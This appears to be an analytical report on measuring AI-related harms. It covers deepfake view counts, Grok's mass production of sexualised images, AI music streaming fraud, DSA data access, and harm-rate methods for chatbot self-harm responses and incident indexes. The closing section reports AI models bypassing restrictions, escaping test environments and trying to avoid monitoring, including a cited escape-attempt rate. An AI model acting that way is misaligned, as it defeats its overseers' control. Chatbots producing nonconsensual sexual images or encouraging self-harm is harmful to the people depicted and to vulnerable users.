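| Made | Someone generates an image, video or song | The generator's logs, which companies rarely publish |
| Posted | Someone uploads it | Counts of posts or uploads |
| Shown | It appears on a screen or starts to play | Views, impressions, streams |
| Noticed | A person pays attention to it | Viewing time and, in part, likes and comments |
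| Believed or felt | A person accepts a false claim, or feels fear or shame | No platform metric |
| Acted on | A person shares it, pays a scammer or stays home from school | Shares, but nothing that happens off the platform |

Sharing a post doesn't prove that someone believes it. Schneier, in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, describes sharing as a form of social signalling. Someone may share a fake to show friends which side they are on, without caring much whether it is true. Comment counts are just as ambiguous, because they include both replies that expose a fake and replies from people who fell for it.

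Some harms can occur without an audience. A sexual deepfake can hurt the person it depicts as soon as they learn it exists. A fraudulent song can divert royalties from musicians even if no human listens to it.

### A few posts make up most of the total

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examines 82,076 misleading posts on X that had more than 168 billion views in total, an average of about 2 million per post. The typical post probably had far fewer, because most social media posts get little engagement and a handful get enormous amounts.

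Under the Pareto distribution, a standard model for such data, a small fraction of posts can account for much of the total. If the exponent α is greater than 1, the top fraction *p* of posts receives a share *p*^(1 − 1/α) of all views. With α = 1.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the top 1% of posts receives 0.01^(1/6) ≈ 46% of the views.

A yearly total of views depends heavily on whether one or two posts happened to go viral. Suppose 1,000 political deepfakes appear in one year. One is an obvious parody with 30 million views and the rest have 2,000 each, for a total of about 32 million. If 3,000 deepfakes appear the next year with 2,000 views each, the total falls by 81% to 6 million, even though the number of deepfakes has tripled.

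Adding up views also treats every view as equally harmful. If 20 million people watch a fake video of a politician dancing, most will recognise it as a joke, and the rest may not act any differently. If 25 classmates see a sexual deepfake of a girl in their class, she has to face all of them the next morning. Measured by views, the politician's video is 800,000 times as harmful as the girl's. Platform data can't correct this, and surveys of deepfake victims are a more promising way to learn about harm like hers.

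### AI-generated misinformation on X

A study by Drolsbach and colleagues allows a rough comparison of audience size with potential harm. It relies on Community Notes, a system in which X users write notes correcting misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note publicly only if people with differing views rate it helpful. The researchers collected posts from January 2023 to January 2025 with notes rated helpful, and had a language model read the notes. The model classified 6,024 of the posts, or 7.3%, as containing AI-generated content.

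On average, these posts had 40% more views, 48% more likes and 17% more reposts than the other misleading posts. After adjustment for the topic, the author's following and other characteristics, the gaps were 12% for views, 19% for likes and 16% for reposts.

Yet the AI-generated posts seemed less dangerous. The language model rated 77% of them low in believability, compared with 62% of the other posts, and 38% low in potential harm, compared with 28%. Anyone using views to compare the two groups would have concluded that the AI-generated posts did more harm, contrary to these ratings.

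Drolsbach and colleagues found that posts rated medium or high in harmfulness got fewer views and likes than those rated low, but more reposts. The more harmful posts would therefore tend to rank above the less harmful ones when sorted by reposts, but below them when sorted by likes.

The harm ratings are only a proxy, since the model judged what a post might do if people believed it. Three trained coders compared pairs of posts and mostly agreed with the model, but this was an easy test because each pair had one post rated low and one rated high. The two groups differ mainly in how many posts the model rated low and how many medium, and the coders didn't compare low-rated posts with medium-rated ones.

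Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, extended the evidence to January 2026. They collected about 152,000 pairs of notes and posts with misleading images or videos, including posts whose notes had not reached a helpful rating. They called a post viral if its reposts, likes and replies together put it in the top 1% for its month and type of media. To compare categories, they calculated

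V = (category's share of viral posts) / (category's share of all posts)

AI-generated content was, on average, 1.56 times as common among viral image posts as among image posts in general, and 1.25 times as common for videos. It made up about 16% of the image posts, so it would make up roughly a quarter of the viral ones. Compared with real photographs under false captions, it got more of its engagement from likes and less from reposts and replies. False captions were the most common method, used in 60% of the image posts and 76% of the video posts.

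Both datasets contain only posts that someone noticed and wrote a note about, so the 7.3% is a share of corrected posts, not of all misinformation on X. This selection may also exaggerate how viral AI-generated posts are. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated posts took longer to get a first note, with a median of 11.3 hours for videos, compared with 9.1 hours for falsely captioned videos. If AI-generated fakes are harder to spot, they may need a larger audience before anyone writes a note. The data would then miss many fakes that few people saw, making AI-generated posts look more popular than they are.

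The monthly number of notes about AI-generated media has risen, often just after the release of a new image or video generator. This is consistent with a real increase in such posts, but two other changes affect the share of fakes that people catch. Contributors increasingly cite chatbots such as Grok as evidence, which may make notes easier to write and so raise that share. The best detection software has also become worse at recognising AI-generated images as the generators improve, which lowers it.

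### Election deepfakes and concentrated exposure

Researchers who reviewed the 2024 elections mostly found that AI had done less than people had feared. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined every case that the magazine WIRED had collected from around the world that year and found that half of the uses weren't deceptive. It also estimated that the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI.

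The harm AI causes is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and a view count doesn't measure that difference. If a campaign would otherwise have spread the same lie with an edited photograph, AI added little harm, even if millions of people saw the post.

Other evidence from 2024 supports this. According to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*, the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 AI-generated items that went viral during European elections, and most of the people who saw them already agreed with the message. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, Schneier pointed out that AI hadn't driven two of the biggest false stories of the American campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. The best-known American deepfake of the year, which cost $1 and took 20 minutes to make, used a clone of President Biden's voice.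 Voters heard it in a phone call, so no platform recorded any views.

Audience totals also don't show how unevenly people encounter false content. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed behavioural research and found that exposure is low and "concentrated among a narrow fringe" of users (quoted in Scientific American), contrary to the common belief that the average person sees a lot of it. If a set of false posts has 100 million views in a country of 100 million people, the average is one view each, but all of those views could come from 100,000 people with 1,000 views each.

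Concentrated exposure makes a general shift in public opinion less likely, but the content can still do harm, because the few people who see it constantly may be the most likely to act on it. Reissman's *What Public Discourse Gets Wrong About Misinformation Online* lists measuring exposure and mobilisation among extremist fringes as the researchers' first recommendation. Measuring this requires data on individual viewers, which public view counts don't contain. The finding is also contested. A commentary in the same issue of *Nature* argued that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think.

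All of these studies predate the video generators of 2025 and 2026. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (April 2026) describes state laws that mostly require campaigns to disclose their use of AI, and reports an expert's complaint that technology was outpacing legislators. The Knight Institute's point about cost looks weaker now, because it is cheap to fake one photograph by hand but not hundreds of convincing videos, and the AIM entry on Brazil's elections alone covers more than 1,100 deepfakes. The point about concentration may well still hold, since it depends more on what people choose to look at than on how it was made.

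### Uploads and streams on Deezer

The French music streaming service Deezer has published figures for both uploads and streams of AI-generated music, which allows an unusually clear comparison of volume with audience. Deezer uses software to detect fully AI-generated tracks. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the service receives nearly 90,000 of them a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. They account for only 1–3% of streams.

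Up to 85% of streams of AI-generated music on Deezer were fraudulent in 2025. In streaming fraud, someone typically uploads tracks and has automated accounts play them to collect royalties. If at least 15% of the streams were genuine, and that proportion still holds, real listening to AI-generated music makes up at least 0.15–0.45% of all streams on Deezer. A headline about Deezer could therefore use a figure of 50%, 2% or less than half a percent, depending on whether the figure referred to uploads, all streams or genuine listening.

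The share of streams is low partly because Deezer keeps detected tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. It had excluded more than 42 million tracks in this way by August 2026. The same uploads might get a much larger audience on a service that recommended them. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as serious, though the small share of streams does little to support that view.

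Uploads of AI-generated tracks to Deezer have increased. Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* reports 60,000 a day in January 2026, or 39% of new tracks, and 75,000 in April, or 44%. The October figure of more than 50% applies to peak days, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier percentages. The daily counts are easier to compare, and they rose by half between January and October.

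None of these figures measures the harm to musicians, who lose money if a service pays fraudsters royalties for fake plays instead of paying that money to them. Deezer's fraud statistics count only the manipulated streams it detects. It pays no royalties on those, so musicians lose money only from the streams it misses.

### When the image is itself the harm

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the person's own post, so the victim could see the image within minutes of the request. The image could humiliate her even if nobody believed it was real, so the number of these images is a much better measure of harm than the number of political deepfakes.

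The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, describes how two strangers used Grok to alter a photograph of a 23-year-old student and her boyfriend. One had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and the other had it replace the bikini with dental floss. She reported the images and got no response. The number of likes the images received would not measure the harm to her.

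Several groups tried to estimate the volume. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, analysed Grok's posts for the Bloomberg article. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives an estimate produced for the *New York Times* and describes another by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. A much lower estimate, by the detection company Copyleaks, appears in Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

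| Estimate by | Images examined | What counted | Result | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | The images it observed on 31 December | Nonconsensual sexualised images | About 1 a minute | 60 |
| Genevieve Oh | Grok's posts in 24 hours, 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 6,700 an hour | 6,700 |
| *New York Times* | 525,000 from 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days | 8,300 |
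| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3 million in 11 days | 11,400 |

Both totals are extrapolated from samples. A company that collects posts on X told Conger and colleagues that Grok had posted 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January. Two AI models then checked the 525,000 images for women and for sexual content, and journalists reviewed a selection by hand. Multiplying 4.4 million by 41% gives 1.8 million. CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and extrapolated from them to a total of about 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

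Sampling error explains almost none of the gap between the totals. With a random sample of 20,000, the 95% margin of error on CCDH's 65% is about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images. The totals differ by 1.2 million, mainly because CCDH included men and children and may have defined sexualised images differently. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is based on only 101 images in the sample, which gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

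A separate analysis supports the lower total. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of over 20,000 images showed people in minimal attire and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. That comes to about 43% of the images, close to the *Times* figure of 41%.

The hourly figure of 6,700, which Booth repeated in TIME, comes from a single day. Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, which would imply about 190,000 images in total that day. The *Times* total works out at about 490,000 a day. Either Oh chose a quiet day or her method missed many images, so her figure looks more like a minimum than an average.

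All of these estimates count images, not victims. One woman might appear in dozens, and some pictures may show people who had asked for them. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH cautioned that it hadn't examined the original photographs or prompts, or established whether anyone had consented. Conger and colleagues mention that Mr. Deepfakes, a site for sexual deepfakes, had 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, or about 11 per person. That ratio can't be applied to the Grok totals, but it shows how much the number of images or videos can differ from the number of people in them.

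The totals also leave out images that people made privately. X restricted image creation on 8 January and tightened the rules the following week, but users could still make sexual images in Grok's app and on its website. A chart of public posts would show a collapse in January. That would broadly reflect the decline in one harm, the humiliation of appearing undressed in the replies to one's own posts, but the chart would omit the images that people kept making in the app and sending to each other.

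Engagement data for the same days would have looked like good news for X. On 6 January its head of product announced that traffic had reached the highest levels in the company's history. The announcement did not mention the images. Engagement counts include replies that object to a post, such as that of a woman who wrote "Immediately delete this" under a picture of herself.

### Numbers that platforms control

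Only the platform has complete data on its own activity, and it decides what to count and publish. Platforms also define a view differently. X counts a view each time a logged-in user sees a post, including repeat views by the same person, while other platforms have required a video to play for several seconds. Adding views from different platforms therefore mixes different units.

Platforms also change how they define their metrics. In March 2025, YouTube began counting a view each time a Short (a brief vertical video) starts to play or repeats. Previously, it counted a view only after someone had watched for a certain time. The following invented example shows how such a change affects a count of deepfake video views.

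| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Times the videos started to play | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| Plays of at least three seconds | 400,000 | 360,000 |
| Rule for counting a view | At least three seconds | Any start |
| Views reported | 400,000 | 900,000 |

Reported views more than double, although people watched 10% less under either counting rule. If the platform publishes both measures for a while, a researcher can convert the old figures, here by multiplying them by 2.5. But the ratio has to come from the same kind of video. Suppose the average across all videos is 2.5 starts for every one that lasts three seconds, but people swipe away from these deepfakes so quickly that the ratio is five. Multiplying by 2.5 would then give only half of the first year's starts, and the converted figures would still show a false rise, though a smaller one.

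View counts also depend on how a platform's software ranks posts. In Drolsbach and colleagues' data, posts from verified accounts got more views than comparable posts but fewer likes and reposts, possibly because X promotes them. If X promoted verified accounts more strongly, views of their misinformation would rise even if they posted no more of it.

Fake accounts inflate view counts, as they do Deezer's stream counts, and few platforms publish an estimate of how much. Deleted posts make counts too low. Chrysidis and colleagues had to leave out posts that X or the users who wrote them had removed, and these may well include some of the worst. A researcher who collects data a month later may be unable to tell a platform that removed harmful content quickly from one that never had any.

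Platform metrics have become harder for outsiders to check. X ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and the paid versions cost more than most academics can afford. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to see which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's replacement is open only to approved researchers. Drolsbach and colleagues had access to X's research interface, but because of its restrictions they could estimate the author's political leaning for only about a third of the posts they studied.

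### Access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is the main attempt to force platforms to open their data. Article 40 applies to services used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the services it covers in August 2026. ChatGPT counts as a search engine because the law has no category for chatbots.

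Under Article 40(12), researchers can apply to the platform for public data, such as posts and their view counts. Under Article 40(4), they can request data that outsiders cannot see, and a national regulator, usually the Irish one, decides whether to grant access. The non-public data could answer many of the questions above, because platforms hold records of individual users' interactions and of trials in which they show different versions of a feature to different people.

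*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference in September 2026 that regulators had not yet approved any requests under the second route. The Commission had published detailed rules in July 2025 (European Commission, *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025) and met platforms in May 2026 to prepare for the first requests. Applicants go through several rounds of questions and have to meet strict security standards.

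The route for public data works better on some services than on others. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch wanted to find accounts that promote "nudify" apps, which produce the same kind of images as Grok. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that Apple and Google gave the group data from their app stores fairly readily, while Meta imposed burdensome conditions. X refused in June 2025, saying the group hadn't shown a connection to the risks listed in the law. X had sent other applicants the same text.

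The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. It objected, among other things, to X's narrow rules on who could apply for data access and low limits on how much data they could collect (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix these problems. MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry out the plan, and that the board of national regulators had found it inadequate overall. Musk is trying to overturn the fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is joining the case.

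Even if platforms fully complied with Article 40, large gaps would remain. It doesn't cover services below the size threshold, which probably include many of the sites and apps that produce sexual deepfakes. Only vetted researchers at academic institutions can use Article 40(4), and they have to study risks to the EU and apply separately for each platform. Someone tracing a deepfake from X to Instagram to TikTok would need three approvals. Researchers also can't find a public post when a pupil shares a picture with classmates only by phone.

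### What reach can establish

Views are still the most direct evidence of how widely content spread. People forget most of what they scroll past, so a survey cannot establish how often they saw a particular fake. Platforms record each view as it happens, including views of posts that no newspaper or volunteer considered important.

View counts are particularly useful for ruling out large harms. Repeat viewing and fake accounts inflate them, so the number of people who saw a post on a platform is usually lower than its view count. If a false claim about a polling station had 3,000 views on X and nobody copied it elsewhere, it did not keep 50,000 people from voting. Researchers would have to check for screenshots, reposted copies and television coverage, which can spread a claim well beyond the original post.

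Comparisons between posts on the same platform in the same month are also fairly safe, since the same definitions and much the same ranking software apply to both. Chrysidis and colleagues' V, for example, compares AI-generated posts with other posts from the same month, so a change in how X counts likes in June wouldn't create a false trend between May and July unless it affected AI-generated posts differently.

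View counts can also help estimate harm by indicating how many people were exposed. If researchers found by experiment that one viewer in 1,000 believed a fake investment video and sent money, then 500,000 human viewers would imply about 500 victims. The estimate would depend on the accuracy of that rate, so the experiment would need participants similar to the people who saw the video on the platform. The 500,000 would also have to exclude bots and repeat views.

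## Correcting counts with usage data and other records

Dividing a count of incidents by the amount of use corrects for growing exposure but not for changes in the reporting rate. To correct for those changes, researchers need estimates of harm that don't depend on reports, or a second set of records to check the count against.

### A precise question and a rule for abstaining

The most developed attempt is the framework by Mengesha and colleagues, which starts with a four-part question they abbreviate as SORT. Their main example concerns chatbots and self-harm.

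| Part | What it specifies | Self-harm example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it |
| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year |

The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports. A combination of partial sources is second best, and a range suggested by experts is third. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains. Confidence in the final answer is only as high as confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

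Dividing the growth in harm by the growth in exposure gives the change in the harm rate. The result falls into one of four categories.

| | Harm rate falls | Harm rate rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure grows | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure shrinks | Receding | Concentrating |

"Mitigating" can sound more reassuring than it should. Total harm still grows in this category whenever exposure grows faster than the harm rate falls.

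### The self-harm case

Matching entries in the incident databases rose steeply between 2024 and 2025, from 2 to 12 in the AIID and from 8 to 77 in the AIM. Without duplicates and composite reports, however, the AIM's entries came to only one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025, which is too few to say much about a trend. The paper's procedure for databases calls for abstaining when either period has fewer than three matches, which rules out inferring a trend from the AIID's entries too.

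For their main estimate, Mengesha and colleagues used company and usage data. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed that 18% were in the United States, and scaled the result up using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI services. This gave about 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that percentage to every platform and every month.

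OpenAI had also published figures on how often its models gave undesired responses in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The researchers used these figures to estimate that 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The table approximately reconstructs the calculation from these inputs.

| Period | Conversations at risk | Undesired responses | Conversations with an undesired response |
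|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.3 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| All of 2025 | 12 million | 33% | 4 million |

Harm grew by a factor of 4/2.4 ≈ 1.67 and exposure by a factor of 12/4 = 3. The harm rate therefore fell to 1.67/3 ≈ 0.56 of its earlier level, which makes the case "mitigating". The paper prints this division with the numerator and denominator swapped but gives about the right answer. Someone with only the database entries would have seen harm grow by a factor of six or nearly ten and might have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to talk to.

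The yearly totals hide a decline in late 2025. On the same inputs, the number of conversations with an undesired response rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to about 640,000 in July 2025, then fell back to about 130,000 in December, even though there were seven times as many users as in January 2024. The claim that "total harm is increasing" is therefore true when comparing the two yearly totals, but false for the last five months of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period.

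### How sure the classification is

The paper gives a 58.6% probability to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". To get these figures, the researchers treated each of the four estimates as the middle of a range. They judged that the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random values from those ranges and classified each draw.

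By the paper's formulas, the harm rate falls in about 82% of the draws, rises in about 14% and hardly changes in the rest. The method then penalizes disagreement by dividing only the difference between the first two figures, roughly 68%, among the named categories and assigning everything else to "unclassifiable". On the paper's own assumptions, the probability that the harm rate fell is above 80%, not the published 58.6%. The penalty is a reasonable precaution when the ranges are guesses, but a reader who mistakes the published figure for that probability will think the evidence is weaker than the model implies.

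The model also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired responses. If they overestimated the number of users by half, they overestimated both harm and exposure by half, and the error cancels when one is divided by the other. Drawing the two independently therefore makes the harm rate look less certain than it should. A bigger worry is that the model can't account for an error in what OpenAI measured.

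### What the self-harm estimate depends on

The 0.15% figure is the most conspicuous assumption, but it matters less than it seems. If the true figure was 0.3% in both years, harm and exposure would both double in each year and neither trend would change. If it was 0.1% in 2024 and 0.15% in 2025, exposure would have grown by a factor of 4.5 and harm by a factor of 2.5, so the harm rate would still have fallen to 56% of its 2024 level.

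The absolute numbers are much less reliable. The percentage is based on users per week, so a person who talks to a chatbot about suicide every week for a year is counted 52 times. It covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the question also covers people with vaguer suicidal thoughts. The first error makes the total too high and the second makes it too low. Nobody knows which is larger, so it would be unwise to quote the 4 million as a number of people.

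The fall in the harm rate comes almost entirely from OpenAI's figures on undesired responses. OpenAI measured these on its own products, using conversations chosen for their difficulty, and published some of the results only as charts or relative changes. If chatbots do better in ordinary conversations than in difficult ones, the 60% figure for 2024 is too high. The downward trend would still hold if performance improved equally in both.

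Other companies may not have improved as OpenAI did. ChatGPT's share of use fell from about 80% to about 60% over the two years, so the 2025 estimate depends more heavily on platforms with no published data. Even if all of those platforms had stayed at 60% undesired responses throughout 2025, the harm rate would still have fallen to roughly 0.7 of its earlier level, and the total for that year would be about 5.3 million instead of 4 million.

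Averages can also hide a worsening problem for one group. Most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers, who are heavy users of platforms where the chatbot plays a character. Character.AI, the largest of these, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Such chatbots tend to agree with their users, and a calculation based on ChatGPT provides little information about these platforms.

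The hardest assumption to defend is that an undesired response is itself the harm. Parents and regulators mostly want to know about injuries and deaths, and the link between undesired responses and those outcomes is unknown. Most people who get an undesired response won't hurt themselves because of it. Several of the lawsuits describe conversations of thousands of messages, and safeguards have tended to weaken in long conversations. If the improvements mostly affected short exchanges, undesired responses could fall by half while deaths stayed the same. The estimate is good evidence that one company's chatbot became safer in the situations the company tested, but weaker evidence about how many people chatbots have harmed.

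### Where the method works better, and where it gives up

Self-driving cars are an easier case because US companies have to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 matching reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so reported crashes fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. They put the probability of "mitigating" at 91%.

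The 2025 mileage is less certain than the number of crashes. The researchers estimated it by scaling up the distance announced by Waymo, the largest operator, according to its share of all miles. For that share, they averaged an estimate of 49% with Waymo's 68% share of crash reports. Using the share of crashes this way assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as its competitors, which itself needs testing. But the conclusion holds with either share, since the 2025 rate would be about 7.5 crashes per million miles with 68% and about 4.4 with 49%, both well below 9.4.

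The method mostly fails for deliberate harms. For investment scams that use deepfakes, Mengesha and colleagues had FBI complaints about investment fraud of all kinds, which rose from about 48,000 to 73,000. They had no figure for the number of people whom scammers had approached, because scammers don't report failed attempts. The AIID's matching entries for 2025 didn't help either, since they implied anywhere from 23 to 970,166 victims. For AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, recorded breaches fell from 117 to 50, while those in the financial sector as a whole rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers declined to report a trend in either case. This is more useful than a false trend because it identifies the missing data, but the framework can't yet show whether some of the most discussed AI harms are getting worse per attempt.

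### An insurance index of incidents against use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, makes a much broader comparison, between an index of incidents and an index of use. It finds that the ratio of incidents to use fell by more than 80% between 2023 and 2025. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in showing that AI is insurable.

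The incident index averages four series: AI Incident Database (AIID) entries about generative AI, enforcement figures from OpenAI, similar figures from Anthropic, and lawsuits. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, ChatGPT messages, the volume of text that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, with spending given double weight. By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index was 19.26 times its 2023 level, so the ratio of incidents to use was 0.196 times what it had been in 2023.

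The size of the fall depends heavily on which series one compares. Trout and colleagues also publish several pairings.

| Incident measure | Usage measure | Period | Ratio at the end (start = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four series | All five series | 2023–2025 | 19.6% |
| AIID entries | Company spending on models | 2023–2025 | 8.7% |
| Lawsuits | Company spending on models | 2023–2025 | 12.1% |
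| OpenAI's enforcement figures | ChatGPT messages | 2024–2025 | 87.5% |

Only the last row compares incidents and use at the same company, and it shows a fall of one eighth in a year. The full index fell by an average of more than half each year. Better detection at OpenAI may explain part of that difference, as the report suggests, because a company that looks harder finds more violations. But much of it could come from mismatched numerators and denominators in the other rows. Most AIID incidents involve consumers, so business spending is a poor measure of how much opportunity there was for them to occur.

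Some usage measures can also grow without any new opportunity for harm. Newer "reasoning" models write long hidden drafts before they answer. If a model produces ten times as much text to complete the same task, and the task goes wrong as often as before, harm per unit of text falls by 90%. Google's totals include the AI text it adds to search results, which many people may not read.

The incident index counts prevented harms as well as actual ones. It includes Anthropic's bans of abusive accounts, so stricter enforcement looks like more incidents. Trout and colleagues argue that this makes their conclusion conservative, since it inflates the numerator. That is true of series such as the ban counts, but not of the AIID entries, where they suspect growing under-reporting. If the AIID now records a smaller share of harms than it used to, that lowers the ratio of incidents to use, and dividing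 by use can't correct for it.

The arithmetic has a further problem. The report describes each index as a simple average of series that all start at 1 in 2023, but several of them have no 2023 figure. It also says that removing the AIID raises the incident index from 3.77 to 5.94. If four positive numbers average 3.77, they add up to about 15.1, so no three of them can average more than about 5.03. The index must therefore treat the incomplete series in some other way. The report's main check on its result was to remove one or two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. This shows that no single series drives the result, but it wouldn't reveal a bias shared by most of the series.

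The index supports the modest conclusion that the number of recorded AI incidents has grown much more slowly than AI use. Trout and colleagues call the finding directional and warn that three yearly figures cannot establish a trend. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, which a ratio of counts would not show.

### Estimating what no list contains

Usage data can fill in one unknown, the amount of use. Researchers can estimate the reporting rate, the share of events that get reported, by comparing two incomplete lists of the same events. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They tag and release some animals, then see what share of a second catch has tags.

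Suppose one list has 200 cases, another has 150, and 60 cases are in both. The first list contains 60 of the second list's 150 cases, or 40%. If the second list is a fair sample of all cases, the first list must contain about 40% of those too, so the total is

200 / 0.4 = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500

The two lists together hold 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different cases, which leaves an estimated 210 that neither recorded. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), which applies the method to networks of causes and effects, gives the main conditions as independent samples and an equal chance for every case to be included in them. Epidemiologists have used the method for decades to check disease registers. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites work on cases missing from a cancer registry and on tuberculosis in Portugal.

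AI incident databases fail the independence condition because most of their material comes from the news. Suppose 5,000 harms occur and newspapers cover 500 of them. One database picks up 40% of the covered cases and the other picks up 30%, independently of each other. They will have 200 and 150 entries, with about 60 in common, and the formula will again give 500, which is the number of harms the newspapers covered. The estimate leaves out the other 4,500 because they had no chance of entering either database.

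In practice the estimate would probably be lower still, because both databases are more likely to include a famous case than an obscure one. Suppose 100 of the 500 covered cases are famous and each database includes 90% of them. Of the other 400, the first database includes 110 and the second 60. The databases still have 200 and 150 entries, but about 98 cases are now in both, and the formula gives just over 300.

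Missed matches have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. If an editor and the AIM's software describe the same event so differently that nobody connects the two entries, researchers will undercount the overlap. Missing 15 of the 60 matches would raise the estimate from 500 to 667. The AIM's duplicate entries would cause a similar error unless researchers merged them first.

*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset of aviation accidents, shows how easily this method can produce a meaningless estimate. The researchers planned to estimate missing accidents by comparing their records with two worldwide compilations, but they had already copied both into the dataset, so any overlap would reflect that copying. They concluded that statistical adjustments couldn't fix this, so they did not estimate how many accidents no authority had recorded.

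Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (November 2026) is the closest work, but it covers AI agents' actions missing from incomplete logs and uses only synthetic data. An estimate from real incidents could still be worthwhile if it were treated as a minimum. When two lists share sources and their entries are matched well, the formula tends to underestimate the total, but its result is never lower than the number of different cases on the lists. It would therefore give a better minimum than merging the AIID and the AIM. Estimating the true total would require a list that doesn't depend on the press, such as insurance claims, hospital records or companies' internal logs.

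### What the companies know

AI developers have the best records of how their own systems behave. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they can collect comprehensive data and diagnose what went wrong, but outsiders can't analyse incidents that stay in internal databases. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that unnamed sources had told Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something outside evaluators would consider problematic. The episodes reportedly included models bypassing restrictions, escaping from test environments and trying to avoid monitoring.

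The AIID had fewer than 2,000 entries at the time, but the difference between the two counts doesn't show that the public sees only a small percentage of incidents. Many of the episodes occurred in internal tests, some of which were meant to provoke misbehaviour. Some episodes were unsuccessful attempts, and most are not known to have caused harm in the real world. A comparison with the AIID would require the number that occurred outside tests, which Mills doesn't give.

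The total also depends on how much testing companies do. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, where the task was impossible to complete otherwise. At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce 7,500 attempts, and doubling the runs would double the attempts without any change in the model. For internal tests, though, the company knows exactly how many runs there were, so it could publish a rate that outsiders can compare across models.

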